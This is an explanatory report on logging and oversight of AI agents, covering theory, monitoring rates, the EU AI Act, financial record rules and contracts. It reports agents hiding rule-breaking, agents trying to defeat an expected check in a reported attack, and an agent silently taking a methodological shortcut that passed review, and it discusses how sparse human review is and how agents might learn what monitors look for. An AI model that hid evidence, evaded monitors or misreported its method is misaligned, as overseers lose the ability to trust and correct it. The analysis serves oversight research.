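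If the agent can erase the evidence completely, hiding lowers its payoff by 3 however large the penalty is, and the agent will go on breaking the rule. This makes a log outside the agent's reach more valuable than more audits, at least in the model. To change the agent's behavior, the provider has to increase the loss from hiding or reduce the gain from breaking the rule. It can reduce the gain by giving credit for stopping. An agent with an impossible task has little reason to stop if it gets credit only for completing the task, but more if it also gets credit for reporting that the task can't be done.

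The result is a prediction from theory. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed and doesn't test the controls in a working company. Gans and Holden apply their theory to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and tried to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. Expected oversight made behaviour worse in that case, but it is weak evidence that the theory will predict other incidents, because it is a single case that the theory was partly built to explain.

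The model also concerns AI agents, not the people who steer them. A company can write any penalty into an agent's training objective, but it can't fine Imre 200 times what he gained by skipping a log entry, and he could resign if it tried. People may respond to heavier auditing by moving their conversations somewhere private, but the paper gives no evidence about how often they would.

### Who reads the log

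A log can be complete and tamper-proof without anyone ever reading it. From three figures that Anthropic has reported, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research calculate that people review about 0.0001% or less of the activity of Anthropic's internal agents. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged.

| | If 2 in 1,000 are flagged | If 1 in 1,000 is flagged |
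|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in a week | 100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million | 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million |
| Share that people read | 50 / 50 million = 0.0001% | 50 / 100 million = 0.00005% |

People therefore read between one transcript in a million and one in two million. Even among the flagged transcripts, they read only one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. That is at least ten times the share that people read at Anthropic, but people may not read every session that OpenAI escalates, so the difference between the two companies may be smaller.

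The Anthropic figure is also limited because it counts transcripts, which vary enormously in length, and covers only the reading that follows an alarm from a monitor. It leaves out a researcher who looks through her own agent's work each evening. But she can't replace an independent reader, because the log is supposed to record her instructions.

AI monitors select the 50 transcripts, and other software filters and summarises them before anyone reads them. This process makes sense for finding dangerous behaviour, but it can miss unrecorded instructions because they usually look harmless. For example, Imre's agent ranking methods by cost would not set off an alarm. Selection by a fixed rule may also fail Gans and Holden's condition that agents can't tell in advance what an audit will cover, if an agent can learn what the monitors look for.

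Companies have practical reasons not to have people read more of the logs. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose AI agents check the identities and credit histories of new customers. Storing every step would be impractically expensive, and the records would be spread over several organisations that don't share them. AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but a person still has to review what they flag. In cybersecurity, where people have been doing this kind of work for decades longer, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

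The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that reading transcripts closely can be expensive. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that these were often millions of tokens long. The investigators spent about $400,000 in API credits, or around $300 per transcript, on AI models to analyse the transcripts and run experiments. They say they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

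They also depended on OpenAI for the data. After their second visit they pointed out gaps, and the company invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The final set still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Three experienced investigators with unusually good access could not get a complete record of six days in July, so an outsider with an exported log and no right to ask for more should expect a less complete one.

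### What a careful reader can still miss

Reading a log after the event is the most common form of oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, examines how well it works. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed first, then average across the group.

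The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the permitted range, and the staff at first counted the task as a success. They had to go back over the procedure to discover that the agent had used one fly's data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The case supports logging procedures as well as results, since no check of the output would have caught the error. It also shows that the log alone was not enough. The staff recognised the shortcut because they knew the proper method, which a general auditor might not. If someone had told the agent on a call to use the best-tracked fly and save time, the logged procedure would have looked the same. A reader could have seen that the agent broke the laboratory's rule, but not whether someone had told it to.

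Passi and Singh studied one laboratory that tests agents deliberately and has scientists who enjoy checking details, so we can't infer from their fieldwork how often such errors go unnoticed elsewhere. Most workplaces probably have less time for checking. Their report also cites a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. Even after reading such messages, Passi and Singh say, users often can't work out why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds a similar difficulty when every action is logged, because the reasoning is spread over several agents and no single log contains all of it.

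The agent's explanation of itself is no more reliable than Grok's was. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

The team with 400 changes can read only a few of them closely, so it could begin with the 12 that nobody can explain, then pick 20 of the other 388 at random and ask who wanted each one and why. If the logged explanation is wrong for 5% of those 388, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such change (1 − 0.95²⁰). The team should draw the sample after the month ends, so that neither the agents nor the people who direct them know beforehand which changes they will have to explain.

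## Legal duties to keep records, and the costs of recording people

The law probably would not have required Ruth and Imre's company to record who changed the agent's objective. The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Software for comparing ways to remove duplicate documents is not in that class. American state laws on advanced AI mainly require policies and reports. The strictest duty to keep ordinary working messages comes from American financial regulation, and many of the largest banks broke it for years.

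### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What a high-risk system or its owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system |
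| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 lists purposes instead of events. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events that are relevant to:

- identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
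- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The provider has to work out which events serve these purposes. Six months is a minimum, and according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, other laws, especially those on personal data, may set a different period. Six months would have been enough for the investigator, who opened the log after one month. It could be too short for the record of a changed reward function, since the change affects a model for as long as anyone uses it.

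These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page lists the start date as 2 August 2028.

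### Does a chat message or a hand edit count?

Suppose Ruth and Imre's company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act would treat as high-risk. Courts have had no chance to interpret the logging duty, but the text suggests these answers:

| What a person does | Does Article 12 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A recruiter types a request into the tool | Probably, if the request helps someone monitor how the tool works |
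| A recruiter overrides a ranking or presses "stop" | Probably, for the same reason |
| Ruth tells Imre in a private chat to rank local applicants higher | No, unless software passes her message to the tool |
| Imre edits the tool's instruction file to do this | Possibly, if the edit could be a substantial modification, but the log need not name him |

The duty does not cover Ruth's message, because Article 12 concerns events the system records automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep only the logs the system generates. Her message is in a different product, and the tool never receives it.

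Imre's edit is a harder case. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment under the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Ranking local applicants higher could discriminate against some groups, so there is a good argument that the log must help someone detect the edit. But an entry showing that the rankings changed at 14:00 might be enough, even if it doesn't mention Imre or Ruth. The definition also leaves out edits made before the product goes on sale, when a development team does much of its steering.

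Other parts of the Act help a little. A provider must keep technical documentation for ten years, and it must describe relevant changes over the system's life. But the description can omit who wanted a change. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links Article 12 to practices such as data versioning and experiment tracking. These would record what Imre changed, but not Ruth's involvement unless he mentioned her.

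Article 14 requires a way to stop the system but does not require a record of anyone using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A company may still need such a record to prove that its oversight is real. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart does not prove this. It recommends evidence such as the reviewer's name, the reviewer's authority to decide, and what triggers an intervention.

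*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. This would make a much better log, and arguably a deployer can't monitor a system properly without it. But Article 12 leaves open which events are "relevant", so a provider could argue that the law doesn't require this much.

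The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, one of the paper's two illustrations, shows that accountability doesn't always depend on such records. A tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares without needing to know which employee had configured the chatbot. The airline would still need that information to find out what had gone wrong.

### Face recognition requires names

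The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd from camera footage. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Normally, two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so in some of the most sensitive uses there may be no second name to record.

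Police who use such a system on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect must also get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts, but they must document every use in the case file. A file with the authorisation, the use and the names of the verifiers would contain several of the details that a steering record is meant to capture.

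The contrast makes it harder to argue that Article 12 requires names elsewhere, since lawmakers stated that requirement where they wanted it. But the list only sets a minimum for one kind of system, so it doesn't prove that names are never relevant in others.

### The logging standards are unfinished

Companies will probably rely on technical standards to decide what to log, because regulators presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for that purpose. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will provide the technical foundation for logging, while a European one, prEN 18229-1, will connect it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. ISO's catalogue page for the international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists it as "under publication", with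 up to seven weeks of production work left.

The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft for comment in May. Its contents list largely follows the purposes in Article 12, with headings for events that indicate hazards or possible substantial modifications, and for events that help deployers monitor a system. The only heading about recording people, "Natural persons involved in review", is in the part on remote biometric identification. Human instructions could still fall under other clauses, but the draft does not treat them as a separate category.

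According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European standards bodies may skip the final vote on a draft that does well at the comment stage and leave the comments for the next version. A request to include names in the log could therefore be left out of the first edition even if it is justified.

A related standard, for quality management, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standards bodies adopted it in July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October.

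### American state laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most advanced models. The largest must publish a safety framework, and the law also requires reports on new models and serious safety incidents. If a company removes sensitive passages from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. This duty does not require a company to record who told an engineer to change a prompt.

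New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centers on safety frameworks and incident reports. Under either law, officials might ask about internal instructions after an incident, but by then the company may have no record of them.

California's law penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, so it could have more effect if companies made specific promises in them. If xAI promised in its framework to log every change to Grok's prompt and who made it, an unlogged edit could break the law. But a company that fears this can make its framework vague.

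### Banks and private messages

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep copies of written communications relating to their business for at least three years. The duty depends on what a message is about, regardless of the app used to send it. If Ruth were a broker discussing a client's trade with Imre, her firm would have to keep their chat even if they used their own phones.

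Staff at many firms ignored this rule. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business paid $125 million to the SEC and admitted that employees had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email between January 2018 and November 2020. These employees included managing directors and supervisors whose job was to enforce the rule. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the bank another $75 million. In September 2022, sixteen more firms agreed to pay the SEC over $1.1 billion in total.

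By November 2024, the SEC had counted more than $2 billion in penalties against more than 100 firms since the campaign began, not including the CFTC's fines. In January 2025, twelve more firms agreed to pay a total of about $63 million.

Mark Uyeda became acting chairman of the SEC that month. He and fellow commissioner Hester Peirce had already argued in September 2024 that the SEC should rethink its approach. The SEC reached no group settlement on the earlier scale during the rest of 2025.

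None of this shows whether bankers changed their habits. The number of fines depends on how many firms the regulator investigates, so it could fall while private messaging continued. Fines also come well after the conduct they punish. JPMorgan paid a year after the period covered by its admission, so its penalty doesn't show what its staff were doing by then.

Some conversations may have moved to the phone. The SEC's rule does not generally require firms to record calls, although the CFTC requires recordings of some calls about trades. A banker who switched from texting to calling could therefore comply with the SEC's rule while leaving an even poorer record. Measuring how often this happened would require comparing samples of the same people's communications, including calls, from before and after the fines.

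The cases are much better evidence that a legal duty alone does not ensure that records are kept. These firms had compliance departments, a clear rule and large sums at stake, and supervisors still used the private channel. A software team with a voluntary policy on steering records will probably miss more records.

### Contracts that make the user responsible

When an AI coding agent makes a costly mistake, the contract often makes the customer responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analyses 14 documents from nine providers of coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google and Cursor. Two researchers independently read the terms to see how they allocated ownership, liability, data use and responsibility for delegated work, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

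They found the same basic bargain throughout. Customers get rights in what the tool produces, along with responsibility for checking that it is correct and legal. The terms differ in how they limit the provider's own risk:

| Provider | What the terms do |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Make users fully responsible for ensuring that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| Replit | Require users to cover the company's losses from their use of the platform |
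| Anthropic | Limit its total liability to the greater of $100 and an amount based on what the user paid |
| OpenAI | Protect business customers against some claims over the tool's output, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features |

OpenAI's condition gives customers a reason to keep records. A company that faces a claim over code an agent wrote and asks OpenAI for this protection may have to show that nobody had switched off a relevant filter. If Imre can change that setting by hand without a log entry, his company will have trouble proving that he left it on.

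Treude argues that the terms treat delegating a task to an agent like using a tool. This made sense when the software suggested one line of code at a time and a programmer accepted or rejected it, but it is less reasonable when the agent makes hundreds of changes overnight. He recommends tools that record prompts, tool calls and model versions, and that separate responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying it out and deploying the result.

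Such tools would help a company check an agent's work, but they would still miss Ruth's instructions, which never appeared in a prompt. The contract doesn't help either, because it divides responsibility between a customer and a provider, not between two colleagues.

The study compares a small number of public terms. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so it does not show what customers in general actually agree to. It also mixes consumer terms with business terms, and its document for Amazon's tool is a service-level agreement from 2023. It does not measure how many customers lack the records they would need in a dispute. But a coding tool that by default logs the length of a prompt and not its words, as Claude Code does, leaves its customer with little evidence of what someone asked for.

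### How record-keeping changes behaviour

People behave differently when they know that someone is keeping a record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) is named after one form of this, in which an organisation rearranges its work to produce the records that accountability requires. The paper builds on a theory from the 1990s by Philip Agre, who observed that computers can track an activity only after someone has divided it into units a computer can recognise. People then adapt their work to those units.

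Their example is a company that wants staff in the office, so it counts how often they tap their entry cards. Some people respond by tapping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon reportedly responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which meant tracking departures as well. The record became more detailed because people had learned to satisfy the simple count without staying.

Something similar could happen with steering records. If Imre's company counts how many he files each week, he can file a dozen about trivial corrections and still leave out Ruth's phone call. If it praises teams whose agents need little help, he has a reason to give help in ways that nobody counts.

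To see how record-keeping works in practice, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The researchers screened these recruits for experience with algorithmic systems until they had 100 participants, from 21 countries. Those 100 answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

| What respondents reported | Out of 100 |
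|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| Record-keeping has changed their organisation | 58 |
| The organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| Employees have pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it | 23 |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22 |
| Reuse of the data is a concern | 18 |

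Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 considered them positive. Some colleagues had become more careful and begun to take documentation seriously. But others had become less active or "depressed", and one respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then restore the original after the audit, which a full version history would reveal.

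The 23 are respondents who knew of resistance at work, so we can't infer that 23% of employees resist. Even if the respondents were a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 32%. More people also reported resistance than reported any change in behaviour, which is odd because resisting is a change. They may have understood the question about behaviour to mean a lasting change, or one the organisation intended.

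The survey also can't show that record-keeping caused these effects, because it didn't compare similar workplaces that did and didn't keep records. Most respondents had five years' experience or less, and the questions covered algorithmic systems in general, not AI agents. The survey is reasonable evidence that evasion and staff monitoring are common enough to plan for, but a poor guide to how often either would happen in a team like Ruth's.

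### Remedies and their limits

Several proposals could reduce the costs of a steering log, but most have little evidence behind them:

| Cost | Proposed remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Managers use the log to judge staff | Forbid this use and restrict access | Chappidi and colleagues suggest such policies but did not test them |
| The company keeps personal data too long | Delete records on a schedule | A legal principle in many countries, but the cost to later investigations is unclear |
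| Opponents in a lawsuit obtain the log | Delete routine records before any dispute begins | Common practice, but courts can order a company to stop deleting |
| Logs contain passwords and private text | Store a hash in the log and keep the text elsewhere, or not at all | Khan and Kumar's ledger worked without the text on 45 real sessions |
| Writing records slows work | Ask for explanations only of important decisions | Mount Auburn's laboratory cut its phone calls in a similar way, but this does not test it on agents |
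| People perform for the record | Compare the log with independent evidence | Can reveal missing entries, but its effect on people's honesty is unknown |

Choosing which decisions to record by their consequences would save the most time. If the scientist in the X-ray experiments had explained only a tenth of the 557 decisions, at three minutes each, it would have taken about 6% of the working time. Spending one minute on every decision would have taken nearly a fifth.

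Someone has to judge which decisions are important before knowing their consequences. Imre's line about leaving out crashed runs probably seemed minor at the time. A rule requiring a reason for any change to an aim, a method or a standard of evidence would still cover it, because the line changes what counts as a result.

Following the same principle, Shi and DiFranzo recommend requiring approval before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people. They warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent. Requests for explanations would probably have the same effect, and Imre would soon write "as discussed" instead of giving his reasons.

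Access to the log needs limits too, because a full trace can expose sensitive data. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for different readers, linked by a common identifier for each action. An auditor could see who authorised a change and under which policy, while a person affected by the change could see who was responsible and how to get it corrected. Ruth's manager would not need either view to assess her work. Shi and DiFranzo studied public documents about agents, so their findings do not show whether people would trust such a system or use it properly.

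Restricting access to the log would be most convincing if the log also recorded who had read it. A manager who promises not to use steering records in performance reviews can easily break that promise in private. He would be less likely to break it if Ruth could see that he had opened her records the day before her review.

How long to keep records is harder to settle. European data-protection law requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. One respondent to the survey believed that the EU's data-protection regulation required "endless retention" of business records, which is nearly the opposite. A company with the same misunderstanding could keep years of staff conversations that it should have deleted.

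Litigation gives companies another reason to delete records. Ruth's remark that cost now mattered more than accuracy would look bad in a lawsuit over a faulty product, even if it reflected a sensible decision about an experiment. If she expects a hostile lawyer to read her messages, she may make such remarks only in person.

A deletion schedule gives staff limited protection. Once an American company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant records, and a court can require more. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI later had to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Those were customers' conversations, but staff instructions can also become evidence if they are relevant to a case.

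Deletion can also destroy evidence of harm. Chappidi and colleagues cite a police face-recognition system that deleted images of people it did not recognise, to protect their privacy. This made it harder to check whether the system was fair, because the deleted images were part of the evidence about its errors.

A team could set different retention periods for different parts of the record. It might delete the audio of a call once Ruth has confirmed her instruction, delete the surrounding chat after six months, and keep the short steering record for as long as the instruction affects a product in use, which could be years for a change to a reward function. Ruth's name would stay in the record throughout, but her half-formed thoughts and conversations with colleagues would be deleted earlier.
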